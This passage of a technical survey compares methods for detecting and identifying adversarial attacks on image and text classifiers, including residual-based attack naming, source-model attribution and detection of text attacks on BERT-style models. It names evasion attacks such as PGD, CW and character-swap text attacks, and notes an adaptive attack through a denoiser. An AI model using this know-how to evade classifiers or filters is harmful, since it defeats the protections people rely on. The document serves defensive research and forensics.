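### How much the residual helps

Souri and colleagues attacked four target models on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes. Their patch attack was subtler than a printed sticker because it could change the pixels inside the patch by at most 16/255. The table shows the percentage of each class that the attack classifier named correctly for each type of input.

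| Class | CIFAR-10: image only | CIFAR-10: image and residual | CIFAR-10: image and true δ | Tiny ImageNet: image only | Tiny ImageNet: image and residual | Tiny ImageNet: image and true δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| PGD | 73.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 88.7 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| DeepFool | 56.2 | 97.4 | 99.9 | 53.2 | 75.3 | 64.0 |
| CW (L2) | 73.4 | 96.6 | 98.6 | 28.0 | 66.3 | 96.4 |
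| CW (L∞) | 33.4 | 74.1 | 71.6 | 24.2 | 57.7 | 92.7 |
| Patch | 58.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 73.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| All | 57.5 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 59.4 | 85.5 | 95.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the residual was as useful as the true perturbation. On Tiny ImageNet, it closed about 70% of the gap.

The largest improvement was on clean CIFAR-10 images. Given only the image, the classifier misclassified 88% of them as attacks. Clean images are trivial to identify from the true perturbation, because δ is zero everywhere, but REDRL had to infer from the image that there was nothing to remove. G probably leaves clean images almost unchanged, so their residuals are nearly blank. This would explain why all four target models were exactly as accurate on reconstructed clean CIFAR-10 images as on the originals.

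The two Carlini-Wagner attacks were hard to identify for different reasons on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the classifier correctly identified only 71.6% of the L∞ attacks even when it had the true perturbation, so a better reconstruction would probably not help much. On Tiny ImageNet, it identified over 92% of both versions from the true perturbation but only 66.3% and 57.7% from the residual, so the main problem there is the reconstruction. Souri and colleagues suggest that this is because images from 200 classes are harder to reconstruct than images from ten, and because the target models were only about 65% accurate on clean Tiny ImageNet images, which makes the image-class loss a poor guide.

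In a few rows, the residual did better than the true perturbation. The residual can't give the classifier more information about the attack, because G computes it from the received image, which the classifier gets in both cases. The two classifiers may resolve doubtful cases differently. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, a classifier that often predicts "DeepFool" would get more DeepFool images right and more CW images wrong, which is the pattern in the table.

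For the same reason, 57.5% is not the highest accuracy possible from the image alone. REDRL starts from the same image, but it has a second network and learns from the clean originals. Souri and colleagues did not compare it with an image-only classifier of the same total size, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the subtraction. When they trained REDRL with only the pixel and attack-class losses, accuracy was 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and 81.9% on Tiny ImageNet, so the feature and image-class losses together added about 3.7 points on each.

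A residual can identify an attack even when the reconstruction fails to undo it. One of the target models, a ResNet50, correctly classified 65.1% of clean Tiny ImageNet images but only 0.3% of those attacked with PGD. Reconstruction raised accuracy on the attacked images only to 37.8%, yet REDRL still named PGD correctly 99.9% of the time. The ResNet50 for CIFAR-10, however, correctly classified 79% of the images attacked with patches without any reconstruction, so most of the patches that REDRL identified there were failed attacks.

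### Why a close reconstruction can lose the trace

Judging a reconstruction by its distance from the clean image can be misleading. For example, the four-pixel model puts the clean image (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90) in class A and the adversarial image (0.23, 0.47, 0.73, 0.87) in class B. The table compares three possible reconstructions.

| Reconstruction | L2 distance from clean | Class | Residual |
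|---|---|---|---|
| (0.23, 0.47, 0.73, 0.87) | 0.060 | B | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (0.23, 0.48, 0.72, 0.88) | 0.046 | B | (0, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01) |
| (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.82) | 0.080 | A | (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, 0.05) |

The top row is the received picture, unchanged. The middle row is the closest to the clean picture, but it keeps most of the perturbation, and its residual no longer shows that the attack changed every pixel by the same amount. The bottom row is the farthest from the clean picture because its last pixel is too dark, but it restores class A, and its residual matches the true perturbation in three of the four pixels.

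A perturbation is so small that a network can achieve a low pixel error while leaving much of it in place. Removing more of it often removes some image detail too, which raises the pixel error.

Gong and colleagues found this effect on ImageNet photographs attacked with FGSM, PGD and CW. They trained one denoising network to minimise only the pixel error, and another, CDD-RED, with two additional losses to preserve the target model's predictions. The first loss requires the reconstructed image to get the same label as the clean image. For the second, they add the residual to the clean image, which is available during training, and require the result to get the same wrong label as the attacked image. This checks whether the residual has the same effect as the true perturbation.

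They also compared denoised smoothing, an earlier method that preserves only the clean label.

| Denoiser | Pixel error | Clean label restored | Wrong label reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error only | 9.32 | 42.8% | 72.0% |
| Denoised smoothing | 19.19 | 86.6% | 72.5% |
| CDD-RED | 13.04 | 85.7% | 80.4% |

The denoiser with the lowest pixel error restored the clean label less than half the time. CDD-RED had a 40% higher pixel error but restored the label twice as often. When Gong and colleagues removed its two prediction losses but kept the cropped, padded and recombined training images, the network restored only 47.6% of the labels, so those images alone don't explain the difference.

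Restoring the label is not enough to recover the perturbation either. Gong and colleagues ran PGD in reverse to push attacked images back towards their true class. With the best settings, this restored 99.8% of the labels. But the resulting images were farther from the clean originals than the attacked images had been, and the residuals reproduced the wrong label in at most 7.2% of cases. The procedure had added a second perturbation that cancelled the first one's effect on the label. It also requires the defender to know the true class.

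CDD-RED had a similar problem with the Wasserstein attack, which shifts brightness between pixels and was not in the training data. It restored 97.5% of the clean labels but reproduced only 37.5% of the wrong ones. That may be enough for a defender who needs only the correct label, but the residual has lost much of the attack's effect and would be weak evidence for naming the attack. Against an adaptive attacker who knew the denoiser and ran PGD through it, CDD-RED restored 36.3% of the clean labels and reproduced 57.1% of the wrong ones.

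To name an attack, Gong and colleagues propose running every attack in a library on the reconstructed image, passing the results through the denoiser, and choosing the attack whose residual is closest in direction to the original residual. In their only example, this matched PGD on one target model, AlexNet, to PGD on another, VGG19. A single match is little evidence of accuracy. The direction may also be unreliable for PGD with random starts, because Mądry and colleagues found that repeated runs gave results at nearly right angles to each other.

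More recent denoisers often use diffusion models, which add random noise to an image and then remove it step by step. This approach is called adversarial purification. According to *Divide and Conquer* (2025), the added noise must be strong enough to drown out the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the image's content. The paper's method therefore adds strong noise where the target model's attention is highest and weak noise elsewhere.

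These methods aim for correct classification, which is less demanding than estimating δ. As *NADD* (2026) explains, the key assumption is that the denoised images follow the same distribution as clean images. A purified image of a whale can satisfy this with skin texture that the original never had. The target model will still classify it as a whale, but the residual will include the difference between the two textures. Diffusion models could still be useful for identification, but that would require measuring how well an attack classifier performs on their residuals.

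### JPEG compression as a cheap reconstruction

A defender can also estimate δ without training a reconstruction network. JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks, separates gradual from rapid changes in brightness within each block, and stores the rapid changes only coarsely, which tends to remove many perturbations. Nicholson and Emanuele compress the received image, decompress it, and subtract the result from the received image. They call the residual a fingerprint and train a ResNet50 to sort fingerprints into their 17 classes.

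This classifier reached 85.1% accuracy with JPEG quality 75 and 84.5% with quality 25, a difference within the variation between training runs. Nicholson and Emanuele also tried compressed sensing, which keeps a random subset of the pixels and fills in the others by assuming that the image is made up of a few frequencies. Its residuals gave 55.4% accuracy, about the same as the attacked images. The errors in the filled-in pixels were probably larger than the perturbation. Whether subtraction helps therefore depends on the reconstruction method.

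Most of the errors occurred at small values of ε, especially for PGD with an L2 limit. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four classes of this attack with limits from 0.1 to 0.4, accuracy with JPEG fell to 72.1%. Accuracy with the true perturbations was still 97.2%, so the attacks remained distinguishable, but the JPEG residuals lost too much of the difference between them. Each class combines a method with a value of ε, and choosing the right method with the wrong ε counts as an error, so accuracy at identifying the method alone would be higher than these figures.

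Nicholson and Emanuele also checked whether the classifier could have used shortcuts. If each attack reduced image quality by a characteristic amount, the classifier could identify the attack from that alone. They plotted two measures of quality and saw no obvious clusters. The wrong labels weren't characteristic of each attack either, since PGD and Square mostly turned a given class into the same wrong classes.

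The test contained no clean images, so it doesn't show which attacks the classifier would name after a false alarm. JPEG also removes fine detail from clean images, so their residuals are not blank. The test also didn't include attacked images that had already been saved as JPEGs. Compressing such an image again at the same quality changes very little, so the residual would be almost empty.

### Naming the source model and the settings

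A perturbation depends on the source model, whose gradients or answers the attacker used, and on settings such as ε. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on their own source model and uses it against someone else's target model. Identifying the source model could show which software the attacker had.

In *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021) tried to identify the attack, its settings and the source model. They ran FGSM, DeepFool and CW on AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, then trained a small network directly on the attacked images, without estimating δ. They assumed that an earlier stage had already detected the attack, and their network had no clean or unknown class.

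On CIFAR-10, with all three attacks measured in L2, this network identified the attack correctly 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. It recognised 97% to 99% of FGSM images, but only 30% to 62% of CW images. For a fixed attack, Dotter and colleagues identified the source model with an accuracy ranging from 50% for CW to 83% for FGSM with an L∞ limit. They also trained a classifier to identify the attack and the source model together, with nine possible answers, and report that it could recover both.

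Accuracy was often higher on MNIST. When FGSM and DeepFool used L∞, the network identified the attack correctly at least 99% of the time. The handwritten digits have plain black backgrounds, so a perturbation there may be visible without any reconstruction. This can't fully explain the results, because accuracy was only 66% to 78% when all three attacks used L2.

The settings were harder to identify. On CIFAR-10, the network did no better than chance at distinguishing three values of DeepFool's overshoot, the factor by which the attack enlarges its final perturbation. The overshoot changes only the perturbation's size, which already varies from image to image.

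For FGSM with an L∞ limit, accuracy at identifying ε was 67% to 70% on CIFAR-10 but 32% on MNIST. The MNIST training may have failed, since accuracy was the same for all three source models and about what a network would get by always giving the same answer. Dotter and colleagues suggest instead that the classifier couldn't distinguish perturbations that differ only in magnitude, but an ε of 0.03 should look clearly different from an ε of 0.2 on MNIST's black background.

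Differences in perturbation size may also partly explain the success at naming attacks. FGSM perturbations have a fixed size, while DeepFool and CW search for small ones, so a classifier could separate them by size alone. Dotter and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing only perturbations of similar size, but the number of images per attack then varied too much to draw a conclusion.

In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on source models. They created 135 models by combining five architectures with three kernel sizes (the width of the filters that scan the image), three activation functions and three levels of sparsity (the share of weights set to zero). A denoising network estimates the perturbation δ, and a small classifier uses that estimate to predict the source model's properties. They trained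 the two together, as in REDRL.

The next table shows the average accuracy for kernel size, activation function and sparsity on CIFAR-10, where all the source models had the same architecture. Guessing would give 33%. NES is a query-based attack that estimates gradients.

| Attack | From the image | From the estimated δ | From the true δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| PGD (L∞) | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
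| PGD (L2) | 53.4% | 82.6% | 99.6% |
| CW | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| NES | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| Square (L∞) | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

As in REDRL, an estimate of the perturbation helps considerably, and CW is hard because its perturbation is hard to recover. But for Square, even the true perturbation contains little information about the source model, because the attack searches at random and uses the model only to decide which changes to keep.

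The estimated perturbation can also be no more useful than the image for identifying the attack. For CW on Tiny ImageNet, identification accuracy was 35.5% using the image, 35.3% using the estimated perturbation and 89.4% using the true one. The result was similar for PGD with a very small L2 limit, but at four times that limit, the estimate raised accuracy from 43.5% to 88.8%.

These figures come from classifiers trained and tested on the same attack, so a defender would have to identify the attack before choosing a classifier for the source model. A classifier trained on several attacks worked better across attack types, except on Square.

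Yao and colleagues also found that the source model was hard to identify when the attack transferred well. Attacks transferred easily between models that differed only in sparsity, and the classifier often confused those models. Similar models have similar gradients, which lead to similar perturbations. A perturbation that works on many models is also the most useful kind for an attacker without access to the target.

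### When different attacks produce the same perturbation

Even a perfect estimate of δ doesn't always identify the attack. On the four-pixel model, FGSM with ε = 0.03 produces (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03). PGD with the same ε and enough steps produces the same perturbation from any starting point, because a linear model's gradient has the same direction everywhere and each step moves the pixels towards the same limits. On a deep network, the gradient changes between steps, so PGD may produce a different perturbation.

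Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, make a more general argument about linear models. They describe an attacker by the model the attacker believes they are attacking, the perturbations the attacker can make, and the outcome the attacker wants. Choi and colleagues prove that, for any observed perturbation, one can fix any two of these and still find a value of the third that makes the perturbation optimal.

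The proof is weaker than it may sound for the perturbations an attacker can make, because it constructs a limit on the quantity the attacker wants to maximise. Every perturbation that reaches the limit is equally good, so the attacker could have chosen the observed one but had no reason to prefer it.

Their experiments show the same problem. They searched for attackers that would reproduce the observed perturbations, then scored how close the attackers they found were to the true one, with 1 meaning as good as knowing the truth and 0 meaning no better than the initial guess. On linear models with artificial data, the search reproduced the perturbations almost perfectly. But the score for the attacker's limits fell from 1.00 with two input values to 0.07 with sixteen, even though the search had some extra information about those limits.

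Models with curved decision boundaries reveal more, because the gradient varies between inputs and each attack adds a new constraint. Using quadratic models and artificial data, Choi and colleagues recovered the attacker's limits and goals almost exactly. The attacker's beliefs about the model remained hard to recover, with scores of 0.46 to 0.72 on the larger problems. On one of these, increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 barely helped. The experiments also gave the defender the clean inputs, which someone defending an image model doesn't have.

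Stronger assumptions can make recovery possible. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, express the received input as a combination of clean data and known perturbations, both sorted into groups. Instead of training a reconstruction network, they look for a combination that uses few groups, and the perturbation group it uses identifies the attack. They prove that this recovers the right groups under certain conditions. Choi and colleagues object that such methods assume a lot about how the attacker computes the perturbation, and an attacker can violate those assumptions.

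A wrong inference about the attacker may be good enough for defence if it predicts the same attacks as the right one. Choi and colleagues used the attackers they inferred to make the models more robust. Where knowing the attacker's true beliefs about the model would have helped, the inferred beliefs provided 89% to 100% of the benefit, even in a case where they were hardly closer to the truth than the initial guess.

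## Why detection and identification need different features

Most of the earlier detectors reduce an input to one suspicion score, whereas identifiers such as REDRL classify a whole residual. A good detection feature is stable on clean inputs and shifts the same way under every attack, ideally including new ones. A good identification feature shifts differently under different attacks, and its value on clean inputs matters much less because the identifier runs only on inputs that the detector has flagged.

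### Two features and two attacks

Suppose a defender measures two features of each input and faces two attacks, A and B. Each feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the following mean:

| | Clean | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The defender can detect both attacks by flagging every input whose feature 1 value is above 2. This wrongly flags 2.3% of clean inputs and misses 2.3% of attacked ones. But feature 1 has the same distribution under attacks A and B, so a classifier that uses only this feature can only guess which attack was used.

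Feature 2 is good for naming the attack. If the defender answers "A" for positive values and "B" for negative ones, only 2.3% of the answers are wrong. To detect attacks with it, however, the defender has to flag values far from zero in either direction. Flagging everything beyond ±1 gives a false-positive rate of about 32% and a false-negative rate of about 16%. With limits of ±2, the false-positive rate falls to about 5%, but the detector misses half of the attacks.

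If the two features vary independently, a pipeline that uses feature 1 for detection and feature 2 for identification detects the attack and correctly identifies its method for 95.5% of attacked inputs. A pipeline that uses feature 2 for both tasks, with limits of ±1, does so for only 84% and also flags about a third of clean inputs.

Now suppose clean inputs had a mean of 2 on feature 2, the same as attack A. The sign of feature 2 would separate A from B as well as before, but the feature would be useless for detecting A.

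A single feature can sometimes work for both detection and identification. If its means were 0 for clean inputs, 4 for attack A and 8 for attack B, thresholds at 2 and 6 would separate all three groups with few errors. This might happen if B makes the same kind of perturbation as A, only larger. The defender can also give both features to both stages and let each stage learn its own weights. The two stages can therefore use the same features, but they should usually combine them differently.

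### Scores that hide the attack's identity

Many detectors measure how unusual an input is but discard how it differs from normal inputs. In the earlier Mahalanobis example with two correlated activations, the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same score. If one attack moved inputs to the first point and another moved them to the second, the detector would catch both but could not tell them apart by score.

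LAROUSSE, a detector for attacks on text classifiers, works similarly (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023, *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*). It compares the target model's last-layer activations for a new text with those of training texts from the class that the model predicted. It draws 10,000 random directions, makes a random cut across each, and calculates what share of a small sample of these training texts lies on the same side as the new text. The average share is the score, called the halfspace-mass depth. A text far outside the training data often has fewer training texts on its side than one in the middle, so a low score suggests an attack.

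This method needs no attacked examples or covariance matrix. But if two attacks push texts equally far out in opposite directions, their scores will probably be similar, and an identifier would have to use the activations to tell them apart.

A feature can also fail to detect some attacks and still help identify them. Krakover and colleagues tested a wavelet noise estimator that detected FGSM but not CW or DeepFool. Once another detector has flagged an image, a low noise estimate would point to CW or DeepFool rather than FGSM.

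### Detecting and labelling text attacks

Text attacks replace letters or words, so there is no numerical perturbation to recover by subtraction. Defenders have to rely on other features, and several researchers have tested the same features for both detection and attack identification.

In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) published 1.5 million attacked English texts and about 910,000 clean ones. They ran twelve attacks from two public toolkits, TextAttack and OpenAttack, against the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They had trained these models on six datasets, three for judging sentiment and three for recognising abusive comments. The collection includes only attacks that changed the target model's label. For example, a model correctly rated "the acting is amateurish" as negative, but rated it as positive when the Pruthi attack changed the last word to "amateirish", when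 DeepWordBug changed it to "aateurish", and when IGA changed it to "enthusiastic".

The IGA version really is positive, so the model classified it correctly. Asthana and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge a sample of the attacked texts, and the workers gave only 67.6% of them their original label. The share was about 81% for abusive comments and 51% for sentiment. Many of the texts are therefore adversarial only in the sense that a program altered them to change the model's answer.

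The best baseline in *TCAB* had an average accuracy of 91.7% for detection and 66.7% for labelling. Labelling means choosing among twelve answers: "clean" and eleven attacks. (Both toolkits include a version of TextBugger, which counts as one attack here.)

Choosing among twelve answers is harder than choosing between two, so this gap of 25 percentage points doesn't show that the tasks need different features. Suppose that twelve classes were all equally far from one another, and that a classifier could separate any two of them with the same 2.3% error as attacks A and B above. The best possible classifier would pick the right one of the twelve only about 86% of the time, which is 12 points lower than its accuracy on any pair.

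### What each group of features adds

A better test is to add features one group at a time and see how much each task improves. Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, did this with an earlier version of the same collection. They started with an embedding from BERT, a list of numbers that represents the content of the text, and added three groups of features:

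| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Text | Visible properties, such as word length, capital letters, punctuation, repeated spaces and characters outside the basic English set |
| Language model | How predictable each word or word fragment is according to RoBERTa, and how predictable the whole text is according to GPT-2 |
| Target model | The class probabilities, activations and gradients of a RoBERTa text classifier |

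The next table shows the accuracy of a classifier made of many decision trees, averaged over the six datasets and three target models. "Errors removed" is the share of the previous row's errors that adding the new features eliminated. This measure partly corrects for one task being harder than the other.

| Features | Detection accuracy | Errors removed | Labelling accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
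| BERT embedding | 74.3% | | 30.1% | |
| + text | 80.8% | 25% | 50.9% | 30% |
| + language model | 83.9% | 16% | 53.4% | 5% |
| + target model | 88.7% | 30% | 57.3% | 8% |

The text features helped detection and labelling by a similar proportion. The language-model and target-model features helped detection more, removing a share of its errors three to four times as large as in labelling. With a linear classifier, the target-model features also helped detection more, removing 24% of the remaining detection errors but only 6% of the labelling errors.

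Every successful attack affects the target model's activations, and many make the text less natural, whichever attack program produced it. Signs of how the program works, such as swapped letters or strange characters, are more likely to appear in the visible properties of the text.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Xie and colleagues always added the groups in the same order, so the text features got the credit for any information they share with the other groups. "Clean" is also one of the possible labels, so some of the improvement in labelling may come from better detection.

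Xie and colleagues say the language-model features make attacks that replace whole words easier to distinguish. But those features raised labelling accuracy by only 2.5 points, and the classifier correctly labelled only about 36% of texts from PSO, one of the researchers' examples of such an attack.

They also measured how much each feature contributed to the linear classifier's scores. The target model's activations and gradients contributed heavily for every attack and for clean texts. A feature that adds similar amounts to every attack's score can't change which attack scores highest, so this result is consistent with the table.

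In the later baseline, Asthana and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT for detection or labelling. Without the three feature groups, it averaged 89.9% for detection and 59.7% for labelling, much better than the unadapted embedding. Adding all three groups removed about 18% of the remaining errors in detection and 17% in labelling. A BERT model fine-tuned for detection may already capture much of what the language-model and target-model features measure, but Asthana and colleagues didn't add the groups separately, so their results can't confirm this.

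### When a feature reflects the dataset or the toolkit

Some of the improvement from target-model features probably comes from how the researchers built the collection. In the abuse datasets, they attacked only texts that the model had correctly recognised as toxic, so every successful attack changed the model's label to "non-toxic". In Hatebase, one of these datasets, about 83% of the original texts are toxic. A defender who flagged every text that the target model labels non-toxic would therefore catch all the successful attacks on that model and wrongly flag roughly 17% of clean texts, for a balanced accuracy of about 91%.

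The decision trees did only slightly better. Against attacks on RoBERTa in Hatebase, the target-model features raised the trees' accuracy from 82.4% to 93.0%, the largest improvement in any of the 18 tests. The rule would be useless on a platform where most messages are harmless, because it would flag nearly all of them. It also couldn't identify which attack was used, since every attack produces the same answer.

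This problem doesn't explain the whole pattern. Without Hatebase, the target-model features still removed 26% of the remaining detection errors and 9% of the labelling errors.

The text features may have a different problem. In Xie and colleagues' labelling results, the decision trees identified VIPER, TextBugger, HotFlip and Genetic most reliably. These are the only four attacks that came from OpenAttack, although some of the TextBugger texts came from TextAttack.

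The classifier's mistakes also suggest that it partly recognised the toolkit used to generate each text. It labelled about 18% of Genetic texts as HotFlip, even though HotFlip uses the target model's gradients and Genetic evolves better word replacements over many generations. It labelled only about 3% as FasterGenetic, which is a close relative of Genetic but came from a different toolkit, TextAttack.

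In one of the paper's examples, a Wikipedia comment, both OpenAttack attacks changed a mistyped "YOu" to "You" and put a space before a comma. None of the four TextAttack versions has either change. A classifier could use capitalization and spacing to identify which toolkit prepared the text, even if they have nothing to do with how the attack fooled the model.

This information might be useful to an investigator, since DARPA's programme was meant to recover attackers' tools. But an attacker could remove these traces by reformatting the text, and the classifier might fail if someone ran the same attack from another toolkit. Running each attack from both toolkits and keeping the two versions as separate classes would show how much of the labelling accuracy depends on formatting.

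### Features that don't carry over to a new attack

If the attacks share detection features, a detector trained on some attacks should recognise others. Xie and colleagues tested this by leaving Pruthi, FasterGenetic or VIPER out of the training data and measuring how well the detector separated the omitted attack from clean texts. Using all the features, the decision trees averaged 86%, compared with 91% when the training data included every attack. Much of what they learned therefore applied to attacks they had not seen.

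The VIPER attack replaces letters with similar-looking characters, which makes it very easy to recognise after training on it. On Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, the classifier correctly labelled all but one of about 2,000 VIPER texts. But when Xie and colleagues left VIPER out of training, the detector's accuracy on the same dataset was only 66.1%.

A likely reason is that few of the other attacks use unusual characters, so the detector learned to give those characters little weight. The feature was excellent for naming VIPER when the attack was known, but of little use for detecting it when it was new. Results also varied a lot between datasets. On Hatebase, where the model's answer alone is a strong clue, the accuracy for VIPER was 95.2%.

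### One embedding for both tasks

Moayeri and Feizi (2021), in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, used the same features for detection and identification. The features come from SimCLR, a method for training an image network without labels. The network learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture, for example with different cropping and colours, and different outputs for other pictures. The trained network turns each image into an embedding of 2,048 numbers.

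Moayeri and Feizi left the network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top. For detection, it multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and flags the image if the total is positive. For identification, it calculates a separate weighted total for each attack and chooses the attack with the highest. In the example with attacks A and B, the embedding would consist of features 1 and 2. The detector would put all its weight on feature 1, and the identifier on feature 2.

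They compared this with an embedding from a network of the same design trained to classify labelled photographs. In one of their tests, detection and identification each had two possible answers, which avoids comparing a two-answer task with a twelve-answer one. The test used SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Detection meant separating clean images from PGD images, and identification meant separating PGD with an L2 limit from PGD with an L∞ limit. The table gives the accuracy with 50 training images per attack.

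| Task | Embedding trained with labels | SimCLR embedding | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect PGD (L2) | 73.7% | 85.7% | 46% |
| Detect PGD (L∞) | 85.8% | 94.2% | 59% |
| Tell the two apart | 61.9% | 81.5% | 51% |

Identification was harder than detection with either embedding, so the number of possible answers can't be the only reason. But these two attacks are closely related, and Villalba and colleagues' speech classifier also confused versions of PGD with different limits. Less similar attacks might be easier to separate.

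Moayeri and Feizi conclude that the SimCLR embedding is more sensitive to the characteristics of individual attacks, because identification improved by the most percentage points. But identification also had the most room to improve, and SimCLR removed about the same share of errors in identification as in detection.

Their tests on ImageNet, with eight attacks, don't show a consistent difference between the two tasks either. With 25 training images per attack, SimCLR removed 22% of the errors in detection and 17% in identification. With 100 images, it removed 17% and 27%. SimCLR seems to be a better embedding for both tasks rather than one that particularly suits identification.

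The house-number test may also resemble the case in which one feature has means of 0, 4 and 8. The L∞ attack could change every value by up to 8/255, which allows an L2 size of up to 1.74 on these small images, while the other attack had an L2 limit of 1.0. If the L∞ perturbations were usually larger, this would help explain why they were easier to detect, and the identifier could have used the same difference in size to tell the attacks apart. Comparing perturbations of equal L2 size would test this.

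Moayeri and Feizi chose SimCLR because of how it responds to changes that people can see. They used data from an earlier study in which participants looked at a clean image and an attacked version side by side for two seconds and decided whether they were the same. Across seven attacks at three strengths, the average distance between the SimCLR embeddings of the two images had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of participants who noticed a difference. The embedding distances also varied much less across attacks than distances between the raw pixels.

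A distance from the clean original that grows in much the same way under every attack would be an excellent detection feature, but the defender can't calculate it without the original. The linear detector has to use the received image's position in the embedding space instead. Attacks that move images by similar distances may still move them in different directions, which could explain how the same embedding also helps identify the attack.

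That position does not reveal every attack. When Moayeri and Feizi trained the detector on seven of the eight attacks, with 20 examples of each, its accuracy on the attack left out was between 66% and 80% for every attack except CW, where it was 51%, about the same as guessing. The detector evidently didn't learn from the other attacks how CW changes the embedding.

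## One classifier with a clean class, or two in sequence

If one embedding can support both detection and identification, a single classifier might do both jobs. Such a classifier has K + 1 classes and labels each input as either clean or one of the K attacks. REDRL's attack classifier works this way. It also identifies the attack, unlike the extra class that Grosse and colleagues added to the target model.

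### Why the two designs agree in theory

Suppose every adversarial input comes from exactly one of the K attacks. The probability that an input x is adversarial is then the sum of the attack probabilities:

P(adversarial | x) = P(1 | x) + P(2 | x) + … + P(K | x).

A detector estimates the left-hand side. An identifier estimates the probability of each attack given that the input is adversarial, which is

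P(k | x, adversarial) = P(k | x) / P(adversarial | x).

A defender with exact probabilities from a single classifier can therefore calculate what both stages would output, and multiplying the outputs of the two stages gives back the single classifier's probabilities. Take an input with these values:

| | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
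| Identifier, after flagging | | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The input is adversarial with probability 0.60, and FGSM is the most likely attack in both rows. But a classifier usually returns the most probable class, which here is "clean". To agree with the sequence, the single classifier has to add up the attack probabilities before choosing among the attacks. This matters more when there are more attacks. With eleven, "clean" could be the most probable class at just over 8%.

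The two designs also have the same training goal. For an FGSM input with the probabilities above, the single classifier's cross-entropy loss is −log 0.30 = 1.20, which equals the sum of the detector's loss, −log 0.60 = 0.51, and the identifier's loss, −log 0.50 = 0.69. Any difference in practice must come from imperfect estimates, from the features and training data each classifier gets, or from the rule that turns probabilities into an answer.

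### Single classifiers in use

Goebel and colleagues use a network with 13 classes, one for untouched images and twelve for combinations of attack method, settings and source model. To decide whether an image is adversarial, they compare the sum of the twelve attack outputs with the output for "untouched". To identify the method, they sum the outputs for the FGSM classes and the PGD classes separately.

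They trained three versions of the network. One received the image itself, and another received the image after a Laplacian filter, which replaces each pixel with the sum of its eight neighbours minus eight times its own value. In an area where every pixel has brightness 100, the result is 0, but if an attack raises one pixel to 102, the result at that pixel is −16. The filter removes most of the picture and amplifies small irregularities.

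The last version took co-occurrence matrices as input. Each is a 256 by 256 table of how often a pixel of one brightness lies next to a pixel of another. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the large counts lie near the diagonal, and a perturbation spreads them out. Each image has six tables, one for each combination of three colours and two directions.

The network that received the image itself recognised 86.4% of clean images. It labelled another 11.0% as the weakest FGSM attack on VGG16, and it labelled 24.4% of the images from that attack as clean. The Laplacian version recognised 91.9% of clean images and the co-occurrence version 94.1%. These figures treat the class with the largest output as the answer. Under the summing rule, the recognition rates for clean images would be the same or lower, because the "untouched" output would have to exceed the sum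 of all twelve attack outputs.

The same network also estimates the attack's settings by averaging those of the attack classes, weighted by its outputs. If the PGD classes with step size 3 get three times the output of those with step size 1, the estimate is 2.5. Goebel and colleagues trained the network on step sizes of 1 and 3 and on attacks of 8 and 16 steps, then added a step size of 2 and attacks of 12 steps for the test. The root-mean-square error for PGD's step size was 0.54 to 0.68, compared with 0.82 for always answering 2. For the number of steps, the error was 3.4 to 4.2, worse than the roughly 3.3 for always answering 12, so the network learned nothing useful about that setting.

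*Using Anomaly Feature Vectors* (Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues, 2021) presents DeClaW, a single classifier for clean images and eleven attacks. DeClaW reads the target model's activations just before a late layer, where each CIFAR-10 image produces 40,960 values in 640 channels. It marks a value as normal if it is within one standard deviation of its channel's mean, with both statistics computed on clean images, and as low or high otherwise.

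Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a clean image produces the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. One value is low and one is high. If an attack changes the values to 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but two are now low and two are high. Counting values in the tails can therefore reveal a change that doesn't affect the average.

DeClaW builds its anomaly feature vector from such measurements:

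- 25 counts, sums and ratios for the low, normal and high regions, and 25 features that mark which of these are extreme compared with clean images;
- a histogram of the values in 23 bins, and its differences from the average clean histogram;
- results of statistical tests, and distances between the tails of the two histograms;
- the image's position in two low-dimensional projections, and the classes of nearby training examples.

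The vector has 176 numbers, compared with about 16,000 activations in the 2017 detector by Metzen and colleagues. A small neural network turns it into one of the twelve answers. (Manohar-Alers and colleagues call this network the second stage because it follows the target model, but no detector comes before it.)

DeClaW counts an image as clean only if it finds none of the attacks. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 96% of adversarial images and accepted 93% of clean ones. On CIFAR-100, without further tuning, the figures were 88% and 79%.

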